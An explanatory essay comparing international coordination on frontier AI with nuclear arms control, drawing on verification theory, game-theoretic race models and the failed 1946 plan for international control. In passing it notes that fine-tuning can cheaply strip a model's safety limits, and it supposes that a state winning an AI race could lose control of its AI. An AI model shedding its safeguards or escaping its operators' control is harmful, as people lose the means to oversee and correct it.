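# Is AI harder or easier to coordinate on than nuclear weapons?

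## How a bomb and a frontier AI model are made, and what is being compared

Nuclear weapons get their explosive force from splitting heavy atomic nuclei and, in larger designs, also from fusing light ones. The United States built the first in 1945, and nine states have them today. For most of the years since 1945, governments have tried to limit them with treaties, inspections and controls on materials. Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people use their intelligence to do. Frontier models are the AI models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, and private companies build nearly all of them. Some researchers, executives and politicians fear that such models could do harm on the scale of a nuclear war, and ask whether states could limit AI as they limited nuclear weapons. That would take coordination, meaning that states and the companies under them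 would together have to keep to a limit on building or using the technology, even though each could gain by breaking it.

AI is now often compared to nuclear weapons. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, judges that this comparison has won out over at least fifty others, from electricity to contact with extraterrestrials. People use it to support opposite policies. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended racing to advanced AI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first bombs. People who want restraint also draw on nuclear history. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, have both suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, as a model for an AI agency. The political scientist Michael Horowitz and his co-author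 cite these remarks to reject the idea in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, June 2025).

### From ore to warhead

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium, which is mined as ore, contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. To enrich it, plants turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in long rows of centrifuges, which gradually separate the lighter uranium-235 atoms from the heavier ones. Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapon designers want about 90 per cent. Plutonium is made in a reactor, which converts part of its uranium fuel into plutonium. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the spent fuel and extracts the plutonium chemically. Both routes require mines, industrial plants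 and radioactive material.

Weapon design is mostly information, and the principle has been public for decades. The builder must bring the fissile material together fast enough for the reaction to spread before the device blows itself apart, either by firing one piece into another or by squeezing a core with ordinary explosives. Someone with a complete set of blueprints would still need the fissile material, and would have to machine the core, assemble the warhead and fit it to an aircraft or a missile. Governments restrict trade in missiles too.

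Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, see a sharp distinction between peaceful and military nuclear work, because a power station can run without bomb-grade enrichment or reprocessing. The United States has used this distinction in energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, whose governments receive fuel and agree not to enrich. The distinction is less sharp than they suggest, because the same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel and bomb material, and France reprocesses spent fuel for its power stations. But inspectors can measure the degree of enrichment, and the IAEA relies on this in its safeguards, the accounting and inspections it uses to check that no state diverts nuclear material to weapons.

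### From chips to a running model

Making a frontier model also starts with something physical, in this case advanced chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them on machines from the Dutch firm ASML. Operators install thousands of these chips in data centres, which are large buildings with heavy supplies of power and cooling.

Training builds a model from enormous amounts of text and other data. Chips process the data, the model predicts what comes next, and a program adjusts billions of numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. The calculation this requires is called compute, and engineers measure it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training is a physical process, but the data and methods that go into it are information, and so is the finished model, which is a file of numbers called weights. Running the model to answer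 questions or carry out tasks is called inference, and it also requires chips.

Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can run it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove a model's safety limits by "fine-tuning" it, a short extra round of training. Developers can also copy part of a model's skill without its weights by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Algorithms also keep getting more efficient, so a given capability needs less compute over time.

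A state that gives away a warhead has one fewer, whereas the owner of an AI model still has the original after its file is copied. No later inspection can bring the copy back. Because the finished model contains no scarce material, controls on AI have to apply to the chips, the training run or the security of the weights.

### Six features that bear on an agreement

Six features of a technology affect how hard it is for rivals to limit it together.

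1. Verifiability. Verification means gathering enough evidence to judge whether a party keeps an agreement.
2. Commercial value. The more a state and its firms earn from a technology, the more restraint costs them.
3. Spread of dual-use knowledge and products. Dual-use things serve civilian and military ends alike, and their peaceful trade can put a dangerous ability into new hands.
4. Number of capable actors. An agreement has to bind everyone who could build the thing alone, or at least everyone who could build it soon.
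5. Visibility of facilities. States watch each other with satellites and other remote sensors, known as national technical means, and the worry is always an undeclared facility, a site that a party hides from inspectors.
6. Belief in a decisive advantage. If leaders think that the winner of a race will be able to overpower or dictate to every rival, a promise to stop looks like a promise to lose.

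Verifiability depends on two properties, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell forbidden or military use from permitted or civilian use. Integration is how widely the economy and the armed forces use the technology, and so how much an inspection would reveal besides a breach. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, but inspectors could tell them apart because the warheads differed physically. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts such measurements with AI, where research into the inner workings of models cannot yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

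*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) goes much further and calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable" because it happens in software, people can copy weights instantly, and training can take place covertly. The point about copying is sound, but the other two ignore the large number of machines that frontier training needs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes the more careful argument that chips, unlike uranium, emit no radiation, so a detector at a border will not find them. This makes diversion harder to catch, but far from impossible.

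### Three things an agreement could limit

"Limiting nuclear weapons" can refer to three different tasks, and whether AI is harder or easier to coordinate on than nuclear weapons depends on which one is meant.

An agreement can limit who acquires the technology. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to get them, and the IAEA checks that they comply. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats this combination of a legal promise and technical inspections as one of the strongest precedents for AI. The AI equivalent would be to keep advanced chips from some buyers and guard the weights of the best models. But the end of the production chain is harder to control for AI. Klyman and Piliero observe that many models one generation behind the leaders are free to download, so a limit would have to keep applying to the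 newest models as they change, and would mostly delay acquisition.

An agreement can also limit how far the leaders go. The INF Treaty abolished a class of missile, and New START capped the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia. Neither is still in force. *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) records that the United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019 and Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023. New START lapsed in February 2026. For AI, the campaigner Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants an outright ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human beings. OpenAI has proposed looser, industry-wide limits on how far systems may exceed human abilities, which would shift as safeguards improve. The first threshold would depend on whether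 developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to UA.News' *OpenAI proposes limits for superintelligent AI*.

A ceiling of this sort suits AI better than a limit on acquisition in one respect, since it has to bind only the few who are in front. Its weakness is that AI has no agreed unit to limit, whereas arms negotiators could count missiles. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations, but no government has agreed to this. A ceiling on computing operations (FLOP) would be easier to write down, but it would allow more capable models each year as algorithms became more efficient.

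An agreement can also limit how states use or test what they have. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would forbid all nuclear explosions, but the United States never ratified it and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Governments' first steps on AI have been in this area. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* classes the 2026 steps as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they don't restrain anyone's AI work and have no means of enforcement or verification.

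Limits on use suit AI because they do not depend on keeping the technology scarce. Klyman and Piliero point to the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, made when neither could stop the other from having the means to do so, and they want a similar pledge on using AI in influence operations. Violations would be harder to detect than a nuclear test, which shakes the ground, because propaganda written by a model may look much like propaganda written by a person. An AI agreement would also be more likely to require tests than to forbid them. A nuclear test ban hampers people who want better warheads, while AI developers test their models partly to find out what is dangerous in them.

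### Is the analogy any use?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), by a peace researcher at Uppsala University, is the fullest survey of scholarly work on the question. It covers 43 English-language papers and reports that are mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear case. Hatz found them by searching two citation databases, a preprint server and the web, then checking the reference lists of what she found. They fall into four groups: the early years of the technology, international strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The studies in the last group are the most optimistic, perhaps because they draw on the licensing of nuclear power stations and because a country can regulate safety at home without a rival's consent.

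The works agree surprisingly well on how the two technologies are alike and how they differ. Both are dual-use, grew out of scientific breakthroughs, matter to the balance of power, and could transform societies and do harm on a global scale. But AI is intangible software, advances faster than nuclear technology did, and is harder to monitor. Private industry leads its development, whereas states led the development of the bomb, and there is no shared sense of danger like the one that followed Hiroshima.

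Hatz argues that the comparison is useful despite these differences, because people can learn from a case that does not match. Nuclear strategy supplies concepts such as mutual assured destruction, which one proposal adapts into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", where rivals hold back from a bid for dominance because each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure. Nuclear history also provides warnings. Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, and one historical study in her sample concludes that AI developers should not put off safety research until the last moment in the hope that secrecy will preserve their lead. The history can also make people willing to propose more ambitious policies, since American officials in 1946 seriously considered handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. Hatz also thinks it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would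 fail for AI.

Her argument is persuasive within its scope, but her sample cannot show how many scholars find the analogy helpful. She left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, and works that make no recommendations. These exclusions probably removed many sceptics. Several of the works she included also warn that there has been only one nuclear age and that it cannot be rerun.

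The critics object instead to using nuclear institutions as a template. In AI Frontiers, Horowitz and his co-author describe the non-proliferation system as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere, and they find no such thing in AI. They add that AI has uses across the whole economy and that its strategic value comes in degrees, whereas even a crude bomb immediately changes a state's position. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception. A *Foreign Affairs* article of September 2026, which Minval Politika published in Russian, objects to the nuclear side of the analogy, arguing that the comparison gives too much credit to nuclear control, whose successes remain in dispute.

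Of the critics' three main points, private ownership seems the weakest. Klyman and Piliero report that firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two, but these figures don't establish whether governments could regulate the work. Private companies run nuclear power stations too. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the American nuclear industry set up its own institute to improve safety at its plants, and Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* recommends that AI firms follow this precedent. Generality is a more serious objection, because it means that any limit gives up more benefits and that permitted uses are harder to separate from forbidden ones.

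The critics disagree about whether governments can control the compute that AI software needs. Klyman and Piliero think they can, because few countries make the chips, but see little hope of controlling models once they exist. Horowitz and his co-author doubt that governments can control even compute, citing smuggling into China and the likelihood that Chinese firms will catch up. By contrast, a study of nuclear verification in Hatz's review suggests that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking a nuclear one if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments prepared the methods in advance. If controlling chips can restrict AI in some of the ways that controlling fissile material restricts nuclear weapons, limits on acquisition and ceilings on the leaders are both worth negotiating. Otherwise, states can rely only on promises about how AI is used.

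## What theories of arms control predict

Even if governments can control chips, an agreement on AI would need inspectors who can tell whether a rival is complying, and a rival willing to let them in. These two needs conflict, and political scientists have studied that conflict in earlier arms races. Their theories provide a basis for comparing AI with nuclear weapons.

### Why states refuse inspections

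States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, roughly 2.2 per cent of world production, and agreements limited very little of it, even though rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less money. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections could remove this fear, but that states refuse them because inspectors learn other things as well. For example, someone who checks a military base for banned missiles may also find out how to attack it.

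Their model has two states that bargain over some dispute, period after period. One of them could arm. The other watches it and can respond by arming too, imposing sanctions or going to war. In a deal, the state that could arm holds back and receives better offers in return. It might still invest secretly in a weapon, and monitors might miss this. The deal survives that temptation if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

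Here λ is the chance that one period's investment produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that monitors catch an investment that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, so it is also the most the watching state can offer as a reward. The cost of investing for one period is k, and G is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than under punishment. States give the next period a weight of δ, which is below 1. The left side is the reward a cheat could lose times the chance of losing it, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

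The lowest τ that satisfies the condition is the "transparency requirement". If spies and satellites can meet it, the states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise, the state that could arm has to open itself to monitoring, and τ also has a maximum, the "security requirement". Above that maximum, the inspecting state would learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. A deal with inspections is possible only if the transparency requirement is no higher than the security requirement.

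Coe and Vaynman also prove that two states could always reach a deal if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, even over a weapon that one of them could build quickly and that would badly upset the balance of power. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would see any cheating at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed. Until someone cheated, both would save the cost of arming. So in this model a decisive advantage does not by itself rule out an agreement, but it does require better monitoring, and the agreement fails when that monitoring would reveal too much beyond compliance.

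The severity of the conflict depends on what the states want to limit. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on making it into weapons. Reactors, enrichment plants and reprocessing plants are large, few and slow, so inspectors need to visit only a few places. Weapon-making is a small activity that could go on at many military bases, where its tests would look like ordinary work with explosives. Inspectors would have to enter all of those bases and would see much besides weapon-making. The conflict is also less severe for a country with a free press, where civilian firms run the relevant plants, because opening them reveals less than it would in a secretive state whose army runs them.

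The model leaves out the loss of harmless uses under a ban, and that loss is very important for AI. According to a footnote, the great powers of the 1920s and 1930s could have banned all mechanised vehicles, civilian and military. Spies could have checked such a ban without inspections, since they would not have had to tell an army lorry from a farmer's, but the ban would have meant giving up motor transport. For the same reason, a ban on all large AI training runs would be easier to check than a ban on only the dangerous ones, but it would also sacrifice the harmless uses.

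### Iraq, battleships and missiles

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to the American campaign to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed to see the presidential palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam lived in them. They also needed to question the office that had concealed the weapons programmes, which also ran his bodyguard. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

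Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers agreed to limit large warships. The Washington and London naval treaties included no inspections, because a battleship took years to build in an open yard and spies could count the hulls. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and conscription let countries expand their armies quickly. Inspections could have dealt with this problem, as the Allies had shown when they supervised Germany's disarmament after 1918. But Britain did not want foreigners to find out how low its stocks had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

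The United States and the Soviet Union made most of their agreements about weapons that each could watch from a distance. An American proposal to freeze missile forces failed in 1964, while the later Strategic Arms Limitation Talks succeeded because satellites had improved. The INF Treaty needed inspections because the missiles it banned were small and travelled on mobile launchers. In the early 1980s the United States demanded access "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The negotiators later settled for access to a single missile factory. A sensor there showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the others. The Soviet leadership had meanwhile concluded that its generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

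These histories show that governments weighed detection against exposure, but they are weaker evidence of how often that trade-off decided the outcome. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the three arms races make up almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure measures the size of the races, which also had other causes. Their claim that Saddam would have accepted any inspection if it had been safe is also hard to test, because he planned to restart his programmes once sanctions ended. The INF case has the most direct lesson for AI. Arguments over verification delayed the treaty even after the negotiators had settled what it would limit, and inspections became acceptable partly because the sensor could check one fact without revealing other secrets.

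### Which technologies allow an agreement

If inspecting some technologies exposes more than inspecting others, the technology itself should affect the chances of an agreement. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) sets out to test this on every technology that modern states have used to arm themselves. It lists 24 and rates each as high or low on distinguishability and integration, the two properties that affect verifiability.

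In this theory, distinguishability depends on whether the military version of a technology looks different from the civilian one, whether it is made differently, whether its users deploy it differently, and how long conversion takes. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to get closer or come more often. Integration depends on how many uses a technology has and how easily people can add more. When integration is high, each visit reveals more about other weapons or industries. An inspector looking for armed drones in a civilian drone factory, for example, could also learn how many military drones the country could build in a war, and could take home the design of a valuable power system.

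The two ratings give four zones:

| | Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Military and civilian uses hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses (niche)** | Best prospects, few obstacles to inspection. Example: long-range ballistic missiles | Modest prospects, with close inspection of a narrow activity. Example: nuclear technology |
| **Many uses (ubiquitous)** | Modest prospects, with monitoring from a distance or restricted visits. Examples: aircraft, warships | "Dead zone", where close inspection is necessary and reveals too much. Examples: drones, cyber weapons, space weapons |

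In Vaynman and Volpe's theory, nuclear technology is not the easiest to control, because a civilian programme can hide a military one and inspectors therefore need a lot of access. States can grant that access because nuclear work is expensive and separate from most other activities, so a visit to an enrichment plant reveals little about a country's tanks or submarines. Cyber weapons are also hard to detect, but they are not isolated in this way. An inspector who wanted to rule out attack software would have to look inside ordinary computers everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the dead zone, and they report that states failed to reach agreements on almost every technology in it.

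The pattern is striking, but the researchers who proposed the theory also made the ratings, and giving something as varied as "space" a high or low score requires judgement. They also deliberately hold politics constant, and say that technology does not determine the result. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth do consider politics in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). They argue that success depends on whether states want a limit, given a weapon's military value and how horrible people think it is, and on whether social and political conditions make a limit feasible. They think a ban on all military AI is out of reach, but that narrower restrictions may be possible.

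### Where AI belongs in the table

AI is not one of the 24 technologies because the list covers only weapons and the vehicles or systems that carry them. Vaynman and Volpe discuss AI in their conclusion, along with other emerging technologies, and generally advise asking how the two properties affect detection and disclosure in each case. For AI, the answer depends on what an agreement would limit.

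AI as a whole belongs in the dead zone. Inspectors can't tell what a model is for by looking at its weights. Developers train civilian and military models on the same kinds of chips with largely the same methods, and a user can convert one into the other with new instructions or a little fine-tuning. Banks, hospitals, software firms and armies all use AI, and each extra copy costs almost nothing. AI scores at least as badly as cyber weapons on both properties. Inspectors would have to check all of these sectors to verify an agreement about how states use AI, so the theory predicts promises without inspections, which is what the United States and China have produced so far.

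The clusters of chips that train frontier models are a better candidate for arms control. They are expensive, and few organisations have them. Like centrifuges, the chips also have permitted uses, such as answering customers' questions, so forbidden training would be hard to tell from permitted work. If the clusters also count as niche, they fall into the same category as nuclear technology, and inspections close enough to catch cheating might be acceptable.

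They are probably not niche. A data centre may hold model weights, unpublished methods, customers' files and military work, all of interest to a rival. Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments protect military secrets first and economic ones second, and the weights of a frontier model may be both. Operators could reduce the exposure by putting large training runs in separate halls and keeping military work elsewhere, though they would then have less flexibility in using their chips. A sensor like the one at the Soviet missile factory would also help, if engineers could build one that measures the size of a training run without revealing its content. In theory, such devices matter more than ordinary inspection rights because they would expose fewer secrets.

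Integration also changes over time. Satellites had a few surveillance and scientific uses at the start of the space age, and space weapons are now in the dead zone. Training clusters could end up there too as more of the economy comes to depend on them, which is a reason to negotiate sooner.

But private ownership makes AI easier to coordinate on in one respect. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, a visit to a private AI firm in an open society is less dangerous than a visit to a weapons laboratory. This helps the United States more than China, whose government reveals less about itself.

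The amount of monitoring an agreement needs also depends on where it sets the limit. Coe and Vaynman point out that it takes less monitoring to hold a state to a hundred nuclear weapons than to none, because one hidden bomb matters less when the state already has a hundred. A ceiling on AI would have this advantage only if a model slightly above it gave its owner only slightly more power. If leaders believe that the next model could give its owner a decisive lead, a ceiling needs as much monitoring as a total ban.

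### When cheating pays

An example with invented payoffs illustrates the effect of such a belief. Two rival states decide in each period whether to hold back or to race. If both hold back, each gets C = 3, and if both race, each gets D = 1. A state that races in secret while the other holds back gets T = 5. Each period counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before (d = 0.9), so permanent mutual restraint is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 to each state, and permanent mutual racing is worth 10.

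The honest state detects a cheat with probability p in each period, and after that both race for good. The cheat also has a chance w in each period of winning outright, which ends the contest and is worth W. The value of cheating, V, is then

V = T + wW + (1 − w)d[pD/(1 − d) + (1 − p)V]

A side that cheats collects T now and may win. If it doesn't win, then in the next period it has either been caught, and is left with only the value of racing, or gone undetected, and is in the same position as before. Restraint lasts if V is below 30.

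| Detection chance per period (p) | Winning chance per period (w) | Worth of winning (W) | Value of cheating (V) | Does restraint last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | none | 17.3 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0 | none | 31.1 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 | 32.0 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 or −100, equally likely | 15.2 | Yes |

In this model, if cheating has no chance of winning outright, fairly poor monitoring is enough, and restraint fails only if the chance of detecting cheating drops below about 11%. If cheating has a 10% chance of winning outright, the required chance of detection rises to about 57%. Once the chance of winning exceeds about 18%, even certain detection cannot sustain restraint, because the honest state learns of the cheating one period too late.

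Coe and Vaynman prove that high stakes never rule out a deal, but their assumptions differ from those of the illustration. Their states can pay each other for restraint, and under perfect monitoring a state that cheats gains nothing it could not have gained without a deal. In the illustration, the cheat gets a head start while its rival holds back, and the rival cannot pay it to comply.

Within a single period, these payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival holds back, a state gets 5 from racing and 3 from restraint. If the rival races, racing is still better, provided that holding back alone yields less than 1. Both states therefore race, although both would prefer mutual restraint. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each side does best by holding back as long as the other does, and races only if it fears the other will. Repetition and good monitoring can turn a prisoner's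 dilemma into an assurance game. In the top row of the table, a state that trusts its rival gets 30 from restraint and 17.3 from cheating, so it has no reason to cheat.

Fear of disaster can also sustain restraint. In the last row, winning is as likely to ruin the winner as to reward it, for example because the winner loses control of its own AI. That removes the temptation to cheat, and restraint would last even without any detection, since V would still be only 26.3. Monitoring and fear can therefore partly replace each other. With p at 0.5, a 6 per cent chance that winning means ruin is enough to keep both sides from cheating, while with p at 0.1 the chance must be about 38 per cent.

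On these terms, the nuclear rivals of the Cold War had an easier task than AI rivals may have. Once both could retaliate after an attack, a few hidden missiles would not have won anything, so w was close to zero and imperfect monitoring was good enough. But James Fearon, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that nuclear powers will remain vulnerable to each other even with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. If he is right, the winner of an AI race still could not dictate to a nuclear-armed loser, and W is much smaller than believers in a decisive advantage suppose.

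### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race to build the first powerful AI in which teams have no agreement and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed. More teams and more hostility between them can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks helps a team more than skill does. More information about everyone's progress can also make it more likely. With no agreement to enforce, the teams use this information only to decide how much safety to give up, whereas in Coe and Vaynman's model it makes it possible to punish a breach. Publishing each side's progress without agreeing on a limit could therefore do harm.

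A race also endangers people outside it. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) cites cyberweapons developed by the US government that criminals stole and used, and pathogens that escaped several times from Soviet biological weapons laboratories. Payoffs that count only the racers' own gains and losses omit this harm, so restraint may benefit the world more than it benefits either racer.

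*IAEA Solution* (2022) asks whether rivals could copy the bargain in the NPT, under which the nuclear powers share civilian technology with states that promise not to seek weapons. In the illustration, sharing raises the reward for restraint. If C rose from 3 to 4, restraint would be worth 40, more than the 32.0 that a cheat expects in the third row. The nuclear bargain relies on sharing reactors without sharing bombs, but access to a frontier model might help the recipient build the next one and so raise its chance of winning. Sharing medical or scientific results would be safer than sharing the model.

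Two models from RAND, an American research institute, deal directly with the approach of AGI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a single round between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both sides end up sabotaging each other. The outlook worsens when Root adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the option of striking first. It improves only when he includes risks that AI itself creates, such as misuse or loss of control, which could make cooperation worthwhile. Repeated rounds have the opposite effect in the illustration, where they make punishment possible. Repetition evidently helps only if states can see a breach and respond to it.

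RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, adds a stage that most arms control models skip. Each government first decides how closely to supervise its own AI industry, and then the two states repeatedly choose whether to comply, race openly or cheat. A government that does not know what its own companies are doing cannot prove to others that they are complying. Licensing, facility audits and chip registers therefore help prepare for a treaty, even when a government adopts them for domestic reasons. Nuclear powers seldom had this problem, because their weapons programmes belonged to the state. Whether a deal is feasible depends on the rival that finds transparency more burdensome, so Sytsma and Moon suggest helping that rival strengthen its oversight.

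Sytsma and Moon also find that verification deters cheating less as AGI seems nearer, because less time remains to punish a cheat. In the illustration, too, rivals who expect the contest to end soon give less weight to future periods. Once d falls below 0.5, cheating is the better choice even with certain detection and no chance of outright victory. They recommend penalties that would still apply after AGI arrives, and say states should design them early, while ordinary punishment can still support them. This has no nuclear precedent, since nobody in the Cold War expected the contest to end on a foreseeable date.

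### Is restraint rational?

Several writers conclude that the United States and China would both gain from mutual restraint on frontier AI. The law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly call such restraint the rational choice for each state in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Just Security, November 2026). In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and release frontier models.

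The first claim depends on the second. By the arithmetic above, mutual restraint is rational for a state only if it prefers both sides holding back to both racing, and would not do better still by cheating. Cheating is unattractive only if it is likely to be detected, is unlikely to bring outright victory, or carries a serious risk that victory would be ruinous. Each government must also believe that the other sees things the same way, and be able to make its own companies comply. If all of this is true, Martin and Kelly are right. If detection is poor and leaders think victory is both likely and safe, racing is rational instead.

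A commentary in Fortune (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by treating the contest as a stag hunt. The shared benefits it describes include avoiding mistakes, such as an escalation that begins because one side overestimates the other. The stag hunt model is plausible for agreements on hotlines and incident reports, where cheating gains little, but it is a much bigger assumption for a ceiling on frontier models, where a secret breach might bring a lead.

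Contrary to the usual case for racing, an article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer two rivals are in capability, because they can then reach transformative AI at about the same time and keep the present balance of power. Closeness does make equal terms easier to accept, but it also means that a small secret effort could put either side ahead. A truce between close rivals would therefore need better monitoring than one between a leader and a distant follower.

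Racing may also be worse than the models assume. Patell and Guest (2026) warn in *Demonstrating Restraint* that rivals who see American AI as a severe threat may take extreme preventive action, even if the advantage they fear is technically impossible. They suggest that the United States could make itself safer by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. If rivals believed this, they would fear losing the race less and have less reason to strike or cheat. But a promise about future use is hard to verify, and the state that makes it may later have the power to break it.

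None of these models can supply the real payoffs. Modellers choose the value of winning, the chance of ruin and the odds of detection, and those choices determine the answer. The models can still show which facts would change the answer, but those facts are in dispute. According to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told Fox News that the United States could not verify Chinese promises on AI. His claim amounts to putting p near zero. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the Perry World House volume, argues that a long period of ambiguity before AGI invites miscalculation, so faster development could be more stable.

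Nearly all the models also assume that both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Chan, in *China is scared of AI*, doubts that China does, because its policymakers seem to think a runaway advance in AI is a long way off and its companies are trying to catch up. Stopping now could leave China behind in exchange for protection from a danger its government does not expect. The contest would then be neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game, and better verification would not produce an agreement, because China would not want one even if both sides could be trusted to keep it.

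## What the record of nuclear control shows

In 1946 the Soviet Union was in roughly the position Chan thinks China is in now. It was behind, trying to catch up, and had little reason to want both sides to stop. The United States offered it a plan to put nuclear technology under international control, and the plan failed completely. Starting the history with the NPT in 1968 leaves out this failure and makes nuclear weapons look easier to coordinate on than they were.

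### The plan of 1946

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) is the fullest study, with AI in mind, of the attempt to put nuclear technology under international control, and covers 1944 to 1951. In early 1946 the US State Department asked a group of consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the chief physicist of the Manhattan Project, to propose a scheme. The consultants assumed that inspections would not be enough, because states would still own the dangerous plants. Their Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, to mine and refine all the world's uranium and run every plant with a military use. States could keep power stations and peaceful research. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no state would have a large head start if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand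 over its facilities in stages, with its bombs last.

Governments had never seriously discussed anything so intrusive for another weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute its appeal to the fear of atomic war, the experience of the Second World War, the founding of the United Nations, and the prestige of the scientists who campaigned for it.

President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to present the plan. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005, a history for the Carnegie Endowment). Baruch had made the plan tougher. No state could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator, and punishment would be "immediate, swift, and sure", possibly by atomic attack. Soviet uranium would be surveyed before the United States gave up anything.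 His version also returned mining and refining to private companies.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All states would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. By then the talks were mostly propaganda. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the American administration had lost hope of an agreement by mid-year, and the Soviet Union had probably never expected the United States to accept its counterproposal.

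### Why Moscow refused

After August 1945, Stalin committed himself to building a bomb. He doesn't seem to have feared an arms race much, and he did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Baruch's plan also gave him good reasons to refuse. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two advantages in bargaining: Washington did not know how far Soviet science had got, or how much uranium the country had. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to disclose both before the United States decided whether to continue. The Americans could then have withdrawn halfway through, having lost very little.

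Inspections would also have been dangerous for the Soviet Union in the way Coe and Vaynman's theory describes. Several American generals and columnists favoured a preventive war, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for threatening one. But the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, and its planners struggled to choose targets because they knew so little about Soviet facilities. International inspectors would have supplied much of the missing information, so Stalin's fear of inspection was reasonable, whatever his other aims.

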